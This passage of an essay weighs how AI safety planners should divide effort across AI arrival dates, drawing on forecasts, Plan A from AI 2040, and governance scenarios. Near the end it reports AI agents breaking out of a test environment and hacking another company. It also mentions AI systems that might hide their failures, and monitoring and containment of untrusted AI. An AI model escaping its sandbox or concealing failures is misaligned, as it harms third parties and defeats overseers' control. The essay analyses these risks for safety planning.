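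Cotton-Barratt also had a reason to expect too little work on early arrival. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon. In most of the other 99% of cases, people will later think there was never a real chance. Few researchers want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste of time, even if it was the right choice.

### Hobbhahn's question

Ten years later, some researchers no longer considered early arrival unlikely. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research imagined a company that fully expected to build AGI by 2027. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work. The company would carry out any plan he gave it that delayed it by no more than three months. Hobbhahn asked what the best plan would be, and complained that nobody had published one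 detailed enough.

He argued that the date was plausible, that the stakes were enormous, and that developers who acted without a clear plan would be irresponsible, but he offered no model of leverage. His own median forecast was that AI would be able to replace a top researcher by 2027, so he was planning for the scenario he expected rather than a worse one. He thought that people with longer timelines should also want a plan if they gave his dates more than a 10% chance.

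Saying that planners should have a plan for early arrival is a weaker claim than saying that early arrival deserves most of their effort. Under the threshold formula for takeoff speed, a scenario with a 10% probability takes priority only if effort does more than nine times as much good there as in the alternative. Writing a plan takes far less effort than giving a scenario priority, so a plan can be worth having even if the scenario doesn't meet that threshold.

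Hobbhahn's choice of a fixed date limited what he could include in his plan. With two or three years left, he assumed there would be no breakthrough in understanding how models work inside, no international treaty, and no company willing to stop racing. His plan therefore relied on improved versions of existing techniques.

One reader of *What's the short timeline plan?* replied that the essay had "an unwarranted amount of doom mentality", and quoted Hobbhahn's claim that a plan without his essential measures would very likely lead to catastrophe. A LessWrong reader pointed out that Hobbhahn had assumed governments would not intervene, and suggested a plan for the same date in which the American government would oversee AI development, improve security and curb the race between companies. Planners who agree on an early date can therefore still disagree about what there is time to do.

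### Forethought's case for later dates

MacAskill and Taylor disputed the assumption that early arrival automatically offers more leverage in a January 2026 research note. They compared scenarios in which AI might fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, the world would look much as it does today, and an American company would very likely lead. By 2035, governments and businesses would have had a decade to get used to AI at today's level. By 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead.

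They define leverage as the expected impact of a strategy, given that AI arrives on a particular date, and split it into two parts like those of the general leverage formula:

- Takeover impact is the reduction in the risk of an AI takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.
- Trajectory impact is the improvement in that future, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

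Some people who question whether planners should focus on early arrival still accept much of the case for it. If advanced AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, and the risk of takeover is probably higher, so there is more risk to reduce. Safety researchers also have unusual influence now because many of them work at or with the leading AI companies. They would lose some of that influence if a government took over the projects or China moved ahead.

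But a later date gives people time to build up money, staff and knowledge. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has grown by about 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. Researchers would also understand the problem better. In a slower takeoff, there might be a long period when AI workers are about as capable as people and still under control, and funders could buy far more research by paying for them than by hiring people.

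MacAskill and Taylor think a third consideration has been neglected, which is how the value of survival depends on when advanced AI arrives. Humanity could avoid an AI takeover and still end up with a small group in control of everything, a devastating war, or values that it fixed too hastily. A slower and later takeoff gives institutions more warning of these dangers, but it gives authoritarian governments more time to catch up. It may also lengthen the period in which AI makes pandemics or wars more likely but isn't yet advanced enough to prevent them.

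Each author combined these effects by guessing four probabilities for each date and multiplying them. The result is the value of the future if there is no AI takeover, on a scale from 0 (a future after a takeover) to 1 (the best future humanity could achieve). In the table, Taylor's figure comes first and MacAskill's second.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
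| No other catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both found that 2035 was the best arrival date to plan for. By Taylor's figures, someone should plan for 2027 instead only if she can reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in that scenario. By MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 54%. They thought that experienced researchers who can start immediately might well meet that condition, but that funders probably wouldn't, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in two years. They advised people who want to improve the future, rather than prevent a takeover, to focus on dates ten or more years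 away, when survival is more likely.

The two authors disagree almost fivefold about how good the future will be, but only the ratio between each author's estimates for different dates affects the choice. Their ratios are similar, though this is weak evidence because they worked on the estimates together. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14 as reported, so on her numbers survival in 2035 is worth about 75% more than in 2045, not 93% more.

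Much depends on how dangerous a Chinese lead would be. Taylor puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gains a decisive lead, and at between 7% and 22%, depending on the date, if the United States does. If a Chinese lead were no more dangerous than an American one, her estimates of the chance of avoiding that outcome would be about 79%, 92% and 94% for the three dates, and each later date in the first row would look better than the one before.

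MacAskill and Taylor call their note rough, describe several of its probabilities as "illegible guesses", and say that on another day they might have found the future most valuable with the earliest date. They had expected later dates to do better than they did, but changed their minds after considering China's growing influence. They want readers to learn from the exercise that survival can be worth more on some dates than on others.

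### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a research team thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving later. It could spend its budget on work that adds three percentage points to the chance of survival if AI arrives early, or on work that adds one point if AI arrives later.

| | Early arrival | Later arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Gain in the chance of survival | 3 points | 1 point |
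| Value of the work if survival is worth the same on both dates | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Value of the work if survival is worth 1.5 times as much after later arrival | 0.90 | 1.05 |

If survival is worth the same on both dates, the team should prepare for early arrival. If survival is worth more than 1.29 times as much after later arrival, the team should prepare for later arrival instead, even if its beliefs about danger, dates and its own abilities stay the same. For a team comparing 2027 with 2035, the two options are almost exactly level using Taylor's ratio, while 2035 is the better choice using MacAskill's. If the later date is 2045 instead, survival is worth about the same on both dates by MacAskill's figures, so the team should again prepare for early arrival.

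A constitutional lawyer who wants to improve the future if humanity survives, rather than make survival more likely, needs a different calculation. If early arrival has a 30% chance of happening and humanity has a 50% chance of surviving it, work aimed at early arrival can help in 15% of futures. If later arrival has a 70% chance and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving it, work aimed at later arrival can help in 56%. She should plan for later arrival unless she can do nearly four times as much good in the early case.

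### Which date should a pessimist choose?

In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney gives opposite advice to people with low and very high P(doom). Someone with a low P(doom) should work on unusually short timelines, because most of the danger is there. Someone with a very high P(doom) should work on the futures that humanity survives, which probably have long timelines.

The logistic model explains both rules. When survival is likely on every date, leverage is roughly proportional to the chance of disaster, so planners should focus on the dates when disaster is more likely. When survival is unlikely on every date, as a planner as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would believe, they should focus on the dates when survival is more likely. A planner who thinks the odds are near even can't rely on either rule and has to do the full calculation.

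Delaney thought the reasons to focus on short timelines were slightly stronger, and suggested planning for the date by which advanced AI has a 30% chance of arriving, though he called this very simplistic. That date also depends on which forecast the planner uses, and ranges from about 2029 to the mid-2030s in recent ones.

### How far do the forecasts disagree?

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 with the essay *Broad timelines*. Some people with "long timelines" now expect AGI in ten to twenty years, which was considered a "short timeline" before ChatGPT. Forecasts from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Ord himself and Epoch AI co-founder Ege Erdil still differ by fifteen years.

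| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | AI matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Ord | March 2026 | AI could take over if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| Erdil | About 2025 | AI fully automates remote work | 2045 |

Some of the gap comes from the definitions, since AI might match every expert for years before scientific progress doubled. Estimates for a single question also change quickly. In 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2041, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* Ord cites a chart in which their average predicted wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period. Thousands of AI researchers were asked in 2022 and again in 2023 when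 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the expected wait fell by about 30% between the two surveys.

Each forecaster is also less certain than a single year suggests. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year, but gives only a 27% chance that AI reaches his threshold by then, and a 10% chance that it does so after 2050. Ord calculates that this amounts to a 28% chance during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next one, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the next term because it is the most likely would probably have the timing wrong. Ord's own forecast is even broader, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead.

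### Should everyone hedge towards early dates?

Ord argues that informed people disagree too much about when advanced AI will arrive for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, so nobody should hold either short or long timelines. He wants governments, academics and civil society to prepare much more for early arrival, because the world is least ready for it. But he suspects that people who already specialise in AI risk may have begun to bet on early arrival rather than just hedge against it.

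A reader replied that most of those specialists should still focus on short timelines. This reader gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Work aimed at the near future is easier to target because less will have changed, and the reader thought that riskier futures offer more leverage for most kinds of work. In the logistic model, riskier futures offer more leverage only while survival is more likely than not. The reader didn't accept the counterargument that later dates may offer more leverage if much of the work should go into improving the future, but found it fairly persuasive. That counterargument is close to MacAskill and Taylor's view.

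Another reader doubted that specialists were hedging well, because researchers who study problems other than alignment almost never ask how to solve them if AI arrives soon. This reader wanted more effort to delay AI. Like preventing a pandemic, delaying AI shifts probability towards a scenario where survival is more likely.

### Work that pays off on several dates

Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive strengthens the case for work that helps whenever it arrives. Suppose a funder can choose among three projects. One adds four percentage points to the chance of survival only if AI arrives early, another adds four points only if it arrives late, and a third adds three points in either case. One adviser puts the chance of early arrival at 10%, and another puts it at 80%. The first adviser should recommend the late project, which by his estimate adds 3.6 points, and the second should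 recommend the early project, which by hers adds 3.2.

If the funder trusts them equally, she should average their probabilities and use 45%. The early project then adds 1.8 points, the late one 2.2 and the shared one 3. The shared project is best whenever the chance of early arrival is between 25% and 75%, and when people she trusts disagree, the average of their estimates tends to fall in that range.

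She shouldn't choose the shared project simply because she would regret it least, since minimax regret ignores probabilities. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a July interview, lists choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact among the planning mistakes.

Good candidates for shared work include training researchers who can change subject and research on detecting deception. The reader who favoured short timelines expected work done for early AI to remain useful if AI came late, but work done for late AI to be less useful if it came early. This seems right for technical research on current models, as long as later AI resembles them. MacAskill and Taylor note that people who come together to prepare for early arrival can also move on to other problems if it doesn't happen.

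Other work belongs mainly to one date.

| Most useful if AI arrives soon | Most useful if AI arrives late |
|---|---|
| Detailed plans that rely on existing techniques | Outreach to school and university students |
| Investments in today's leading AI companies | Support for candidates for junior political office |
| Policies suited to current governments and companies | A strong AI safety community in China |

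Some of the slow work in the right column has to start now, alongside the work in the left column, even though planners will have more time if AI arrives late. A student who first hears about AI safety in 2035 can't have ten years' experience by 2036, and a research field takes years to grow however much money it receives. Ord recalls not knowing what "AI governance" meant when he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field. A decade later, it had hundreds of practitioners.

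The chance that AI arrives first often weakens the case for slow projects less than it appears to. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. By Kokotajlo's forecast, it would keep less than half. When someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that accounting for AI timelines leaves it the best option about half the time.

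Different people can also plan for different arrival dates. Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI companies and in important government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all share the same forecast. Ord similarly told Wiblin that he wanted the effort as a whole to balance work on short and long timelines, though he agreed that work on short ones is more concrete and more neglected.

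Public warnings are harder to divide because everyone hears them. The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, took its date from Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. His median had moved to 2028 before they finished, and a co-author explained to Ord's readers that changing a nearly complete draft would have been a lot of work. One reader worried that if 2027 passes quietly, the public will decide that the forecasters are always wrong. Someone else replied that experts should warn people about a serious danger that could come sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. Ord suggested telling the public that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040.

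## What would a plan for a dangerous but survivable takeoff contain, and what would it cost?

A few people have written detailed plans for an early and fast takeoff. The imaginary company in Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, for example, has about three years to prepare before AI takes over AI research and one year after that to use what it has prepared. It therefore has no use for a project that takes a decade, and it needs a different plan from a company with twenty years.

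*AI 2040* is a much longer plan, written for governments. In its launch post, the AI Futures Project says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario if the American and Chinese governments hadn't acted. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained why he considers such a future dangerous but survivable. He thinks people will more likely than not lose control of their AI systems if companies race, but that alignment is probably solvable with enough time. He thinks three months would be far too little, and he isn't sure human researchers could do it in ten years. With the help of a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, they might need only a few years.

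He gave several reasons why a few months wouldn't be enough. An AI system might hide its failures, and researchers may have to pause more than once. Five pauses of four months each on the way to superintelligence would add up to twenty months. Safety measures can also take time themselves.

### What Plan A contains

Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make. They would then track down the existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them, because most are in data centres the size of small cities and sales records lead to many of the rest. All these chips would go to data centres that both sides can inspect.

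The governments would then jointly raise a ceiling on AI ability. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and set those systems to work on alignment. Developers would monitor AI systems they didn't fully trust and restrict what those systems could access. In the scenario, people trust AI enough by about 2040 to let it become more capable, but they could extend the pause if they didn't yet trust it.

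Developers would also have to publish their research, so that safety researchers everywhere could build on it and other companies could catch up with the leaders. The United States would build its newer data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that if the deal failed, each government could destroy the other's without starting a world war. A new race would then begin with roughly the computing power that existed before the deal.

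Some parts of the plan depend heavily on assumptions about AI and about governments.

| Part of Plan A | What has to be true | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on rapid, AI-run research | AI will soon be able to automate AI research | Governments hold back progress that wasn't dangerous |
| Inspection of data centres | Dangerous AI needs a great many chips | A hidden project can build it |
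| Long pause at expert-level AI | People can contain such systems and get honest work from them | The pause produces no solution, or the systems escape |
| Threat to destroy data centres | Governments would carry it out | A failed deal leads to a faster race |

The second assumption gets weaker with time, which is one reason the authors don't propose a longer delay. They calculate that a government that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to build a decisive AI with them. But as chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers may eventually be enough. Agreements also break down over time. The United States and Russia kept their nuclear arms treaties going for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

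The equipment is cheap compared with what it would protect. Kokotajlo estimated that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that later equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion building. He said governments could start without the equipment by sending people to check by touch that the chips were cold. But the data centres would then earn nothing until new ones were ready, which might take six to eighteen months. Investing early in inspection devices would avoid most of that loss.

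### One danger, five political responses

Nobody can carry out Plan A alone, so the scenario also describes what might happen if governments were willing to do less, or more. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Greenblatt as one of the scenario's six named authors.

| Plan | What governments do | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| D | Let the companies race, and help them to beat China | None |
| C | Regulate American companies, but lightly enough to stay ahead of China | A few months |
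| B | Do the same, and also sabotage Chinese AI | A few months, and longer in China |
| A | Agree with China to slow down, with mutual inspection | About ten years |
| S | Shut down frontier AI development | No fixed end |

Here the technical danger stays much the same, and politics determines which plan is possible. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at only 5% to 20%, so anyone who prepares only for Plan A is preparing for a political situation that the project considers unlikely. The project partly allowed for this by writing the technical roadmap for alignment with Plan C in mind, under which researchers would have much less time.

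Preparation can also make a better plan more likely. Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. Suppose that humanity's chance of survival is 85% with Plan A and, to pick a number for illustration, 40% without it. An inspection device that raised the chance of Plan A from 10% to 12% would then add 0.9 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. That is a large gain from one device, even though governments would probably still choose another plan.

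A critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario objected that its deal would let governments see each other's computing but includes no procedure for deciding what to allow. Kokotajlo replied that governments would at first argue case by case, with a lot of threatening and pleading, and might develop a more formal process later. He thought the most likely failure was that regulators would approve a dangerous system by mistake, especially in the early years. A formal procedure wouldn't prevent that by itself, but officials would probably make more mistakes if they had to improvise one during a crisis.

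### Measures that are ready at any time

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. Because the date is uncertain, they want an "anytime" approach rather than a plan for a particular year. It would use measures that a developer can add quickly to the way it already trains its models. They acknowledge that this may mean giving up the stronger theoretical guarantees that some other methods might offer, but nobody knows whether those methods will be ready in time.

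They also accept that AI could speed up its own development until people have very little time to react. But they don't plan for a leap straight from today's chatbots to a system that makes all human work obsolete, because they think developers would almost certainly have overlooked some major problem in that case. They assume instead that ability rises fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research. In effect, they plan for scenarios they consider survivable and leave out one they consider hopeless, though they also consider such a leap unlikely because AI hasn't progressed that way so far.

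Smooth progress can still be fast, as in Christiano's prediction. Suppose AI gets from its present level to a dangerous one in ten steps. Researchers have a year to test their methods after each step if that takes ten years, but about two weeks if it takes five months. In that case, Shah and colleagues expect to hand more of the safety work to AI systems, so their approach depends on whether those systems do the work honestly.

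The approach covers AI that matches or exceeds 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, but leaves new dangers from superintelligence for later. Leaving them for later is reasonable if developers stop at that level or keep revising their methods as they pass it. In Clymer's scenario, they would have about a year to do so.

### Four ways governments might respond

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe four scenarios that differ in what governments do, and list about 400 research questions that bear on them. They rate each scenario on four risks: people losing control of AI, criminals or terrorists misusing it, great powers going to war, and a bad regime becoming permanent.

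| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop AI development, then stop it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project: the American government races for control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies continue much as they do now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries hold one another back by threatening to wreck AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

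These ratings are judgements, and they seem to describe each scenario once it is under way. The table lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the first scenario but doesn't lower its ratings for that. A planner using the table to decide where to work would have to multiply each scenario's ratings by the chance of reaching it, as she would with Plan A.

Barnett and Scher's case against a National Project is easier to check because they list seven things the project must do: keep its lead, keep powerful AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, avoid building misaligned systems, turn its lead into lasting dominance, and avoid a seizure of power at home. If each had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of achieving all seven would be 21%. At 90% each, it would be 48%. Success at one probably makes some of the others easier, so the true figure could be higher,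 but a project that needs so many things to go right is a poor choice if an alternative needs fewer.

The forum post *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* interprets their report this way, and says the Off Switch and Halt depends on the fewest conditions. The post recommends outlining several broad futures before working out any of them in detail, because each broad future is more likely than any detailed version of it. If a detailed scenario depends on five further developments, each with a 70% chance of going as expected, it covers only about 17% of the probability of the broad future it started from.

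Barnett and Scher also separate the ability to halt AI development from the decision to halt it. Building an off switch means creating the laws, institutions and technical tools to stop development on demand. They think even people who doubt the alignment problem should want one, since the same tools would help against terrorism and other threats. In the flood example, the off switch is a sluice gate that the town installs but leaves open. The town could close it later, but somebody has to decide who may do so.

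### What helps in every scenario?

*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes an even looser approach. It recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and AI projects that are both successful and careful, and describes working on these as about as much of a plan as people need for now. The table below sorts these and other measures by where they would be useful.

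| Measure | Where it helps |
|---|---|
| Alignment research on present-day models | Every scenario, unless future AI is very different |
| Government staff who can test and understand AI | Every scenario |
| Records of where advanced chips are | Every scenario, especially a deal or a halt |
| Protection against theft of models | Nearly every scenario |
| Devices to inspect data centres | A deal or a halt, and perhaps domestic regulation |
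| A list of safety research ready to give to AI systems | Any scenario in which AI automates research |
| A careful company at the front of the field | Mainly a race |
| Measurement of the American lead over China | Mainly a race |
| Data centres that a rival can destroy | Plan A only |
| Sabotage of a rival's AI | Plan B or Threat of Sabotage only |
| Enforcement of a lasting ban on AI research | Plan S or a halt only |

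Protection against theft seems to help in every scenario except one that Barnett and Scher point out, a balance in which threats of sabotage keep the peace. That balance needs security good enough to stop terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Of the measures that help in only one or two scenarios, sabotage is the riskiest, because an attack meant to serve Plan B could destroy the trust that Plan A requires.

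### Do developers act on such plans?

The leading companies have written down at least part of what they would do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies and found that all three set conditions for halting development if safeguards proved inadequate, and expressed an intention to explore outside oversight. Setting conditions for halting is the right form for a plan made under uncertainty, because the developer acts on what it observes and doesn't have to predict the year of takeoff.

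But METR also noted that the policies might change as developers learned more. Some changes are necessary, since nobody can write good tests for systems that don't exist yet. But a company under pressure can also relax a condition just before it would apply. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), the companies refer serious cases to their own boards, councils and advisory groups. Those people may decide well, but they work for, or oversee, an organisation that loses money and falls behind its rivals when it stops.

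Outside rules make such a change harder. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company says its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks and goes beyond what the law requires. The promises that matter most in a dangerous takeoff are therefore still largely voluntary.

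A plan could also require developers to argue for permission to continue by making a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safety case against misuse. A developer can show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that determined testers failed to get past its safeguards. The first kind stops being available as models improve, so a plan for a fast takeoff has to rely on the second, which is harder to make convincing. Safety cases also take time to write and check. If a review takes three months and a new model is ready every month, developers must either delay the models or treat the review as a formality.

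Some researchers at Anthropic have proposed a rule for what to do when a model fails. They would audit it at several points in training, rewind when they saw signs of misalignment, and try again with what they had learned. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment didn't seem tractable. Repeated failures could show that the world is in a worse scenario than the company had hoped. Because a company in a race can always find a reason to try again, the rule works only if somebody has decided in advance how many failures should trigger the change of plans.

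Some of these preparations were tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo called this a worse case of misalignment than he had expected by then. It is also evidence against plans that assume testing is secure, because the harm came from the test itself. OpenAI could at least see what had happened and learn from it. Kokotajlo worries more about a failure that stays hidden until it is too late, and responding well to visible incidents doesn't show that a developer can deal with hidden ones.

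### Restrictions without benefit

If the dangerous takeoff doesn't come, people will have made sacrifices for protection they didn't need. Scott Alexander accepts this in *Introducing Plan A*. He defends the plan by arguing that powerful AI would create so much wealth that even a slow path would bring cures and growth sooner than most optimists expect. But he concedes that if AI would only ever produce some useful inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything. His defence therefore works only if the scenario is roughly right, so someone who expects ordinary progress has no reason to accept it.

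Tom Davidson of Forethought describes a more serious drawback in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A holds back software at first but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as without the deal, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If it failed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast and might take less than a day.

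This matters more if the world was in less danger to begin with. Davidson notes that if extinction was 99% likely anyway, more speed can hardly make things worse. But if the risk was 10% and a shortage of computing power would have prevented any explosion, a failed deal could cause the fast takeoff it was meant to prevent.

To see how reliable the deal would have to be, suppose (the numbers are invented) that humanity has a 95% chance of survival if the deal holds and a 10% chance if it fails.

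| Chance of survival without the deal | How likely the deal must be to hold |
|---|---|
| 30% | 24% |
| 60% | 59% |
| 90% | 94% |

A pessimist can support an agreement too shaky for an optimist, who should insist on a very solid one. The two can therefore disagree about whether to sign a deal even if they agree on every detail of how it would work.

The AI Futures Project's answer to this problem is to threaten to destroy data centres, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. In a nuclear stand-off, fear of retaliation keeps both sides from attacking. Here, the same fear would make a government hesitate to strike a rival it caught cheating, so the rival would get away with it. To stop a quick recovery, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. Davidson suggests keeping computing power fixed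 at first and improving software slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. He isn't sure which approach is safer overall, because running large models whose reasoning people can read may be safer than getting more out of smaller ones.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, replies that speed may not be the main source of risk. After several years of a deal, researchers would know more about alignment, which could make a later explosion less dangerous than an early one, even if it were faster. The review also suggests that an explosion might not automatically go as fast as it could. This is a fair reply if the explosion lasts months. If it lasts less than a day, people would need to have finished their safety work beforehand, so the reply depends on how much they had learned by the time the deal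 broke down.

Restrictions can also do political harm. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that if power in the hands of politicians is a worse problem than AI, concentrating it further would aggravate the larger problem to solve the smaller one. Kokotajlo replied to similar worries that he wasn't proposing a world authority. Under his proposal, each country would regulate its own companies, and open research would keep any of them from getting far ahead. A total ban would be harder to defend on this point. The LessWrong review predicts that slowing AI research tenfold would require massive and intrusive surveillance. This gives anyone unsure about the scenario a reason to build the means of inspection first and leave the heaviest restrictions until there is more evidence.

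### Haste that helps only in a short race

A developer that expects to have very little time will choose methods it can use soon, as Google DeepMind did. If AI then takes twenty years, the developer may have spent years refining crude methods instead of developing better ones. Suppose a quick method adds three percentage points to the chance of survival no matter when AI arrives, while a thorough one adds eight points, but only if AI arrives after the research is finished. The quick method is better only if the chance that AI arrives before the research is finished is above 62.5%. The developer can reduce the loss from a late arrival by giving part of its budget to slow research, which is easier to afford when the quick methods fit into work it already does.

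Racing to lead AI development is a more dangerous way to hurry. Supporters of careful AI companies hope that one of them will be ahead at the decisive moment and able to slow down. The *Playbook* essay recommends this strategy but admits that it is highly controversial and that many of its readers think it does more harm than good. A careful leader might decide the outcome if the race ends within two years, but over twenty years rivals have time to catch up, and the company may only have made everyone go faster.

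Recent evidence weakens the case for racing ahead in order to slow down later, even if the race is short. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of the others in late 2025. A later check by the same team estimated the lead at zero to two months. A company with so small a lead can't slow down for long before another overtakes it. Supporters can reply that governments might slow all American companies together and use the country's lead over China instead, as Plan C proposes. That would need regulation, which a company can ask for without racing.

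### When readers take a plan for a forecast

Planners who warn about an early takeoff also risk their reputations if it doesn't come, as American health officials did after the swine flu programme. The risk is greater if readers think the planners predicted it. *AI 2027* shows how easily this happens. It described AI taking over coding and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027, and it reached millions of people, including the American vice-president. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but the single year in the title was easier to remember than the qualification. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct common misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

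*AI 2027* described what its authors considered a realistic course of events, not a worst case chosen for planning. It included many figures that people could check, and in February 2026 its authors checked the first year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, but that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

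| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a software-engineering test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The authors used the result to revise their dates. When the scenario was published in April 2025, its predicted takeoff was 21 to 33 months away. At 65% of the predicted speed, takeoff would be 32 to 51 months away, between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

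These dates depend on the averaging method. The authors averaged by category because seven of the fifteen individual predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. The median of the individual predictions would have given a pace of 84%, and the same calculation would then have put the start of the takeoff in about May 2027. The authors were also grading their own predictions, but they published every prediction and result, admitted an error in one of their original graphs, and said that their estimate of how much AI speeds up research had been too high from the start. One of them later told readers of Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

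Their forecasts moved in both directions. By the end of 2025 they expected a later takeoff than they had at the start of the year. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, but by July his median for full automation of AI research, a harder task, was the end of 2028. Anyone who had treated *AI 2027* as a fixed prediction would have concluded in February that the danger was receding, and had to reverse that conclusion by July.

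Labeling a scenario as a recommendation helps, but readers may still mistake it for a forecast. *AI 2040* is labeled a recommendation, but the same people wrote *AI 2027*, and their record as forecasters may lead readers to treat the new scenario as a prediction too. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi mentions that Greenblatt came second among 413 entrants in a contest to forecast AI in 2025. Kokotajlo admitted that the new scenario could have been clearer about which parts the authors recommend. In it, the American government gives foreigners a smaller share of the wealth from AI than its own citizens. The authors recommend sharing the wealth, but the unequal shares are only their guess at what a government would do, and Kokotajlo would prefer equal shares in the long run. They published a separate list of assumptions to clarify this, but it will help only the readers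 who open it.

A planner can avoid much of this by tying her plan to events. If she promises to act when AI can do a certain kind of research without help, she doesn't have to defend a predicted year, and she won't look foolish if the event comes late. Shah and colleagues similarly propose preparing safeguards according to forecasts of when a model will reach a dangerous level of ability. The planner still needs a rough date for anything that takes years to build, and she has to revise it in public when the evidence changes.
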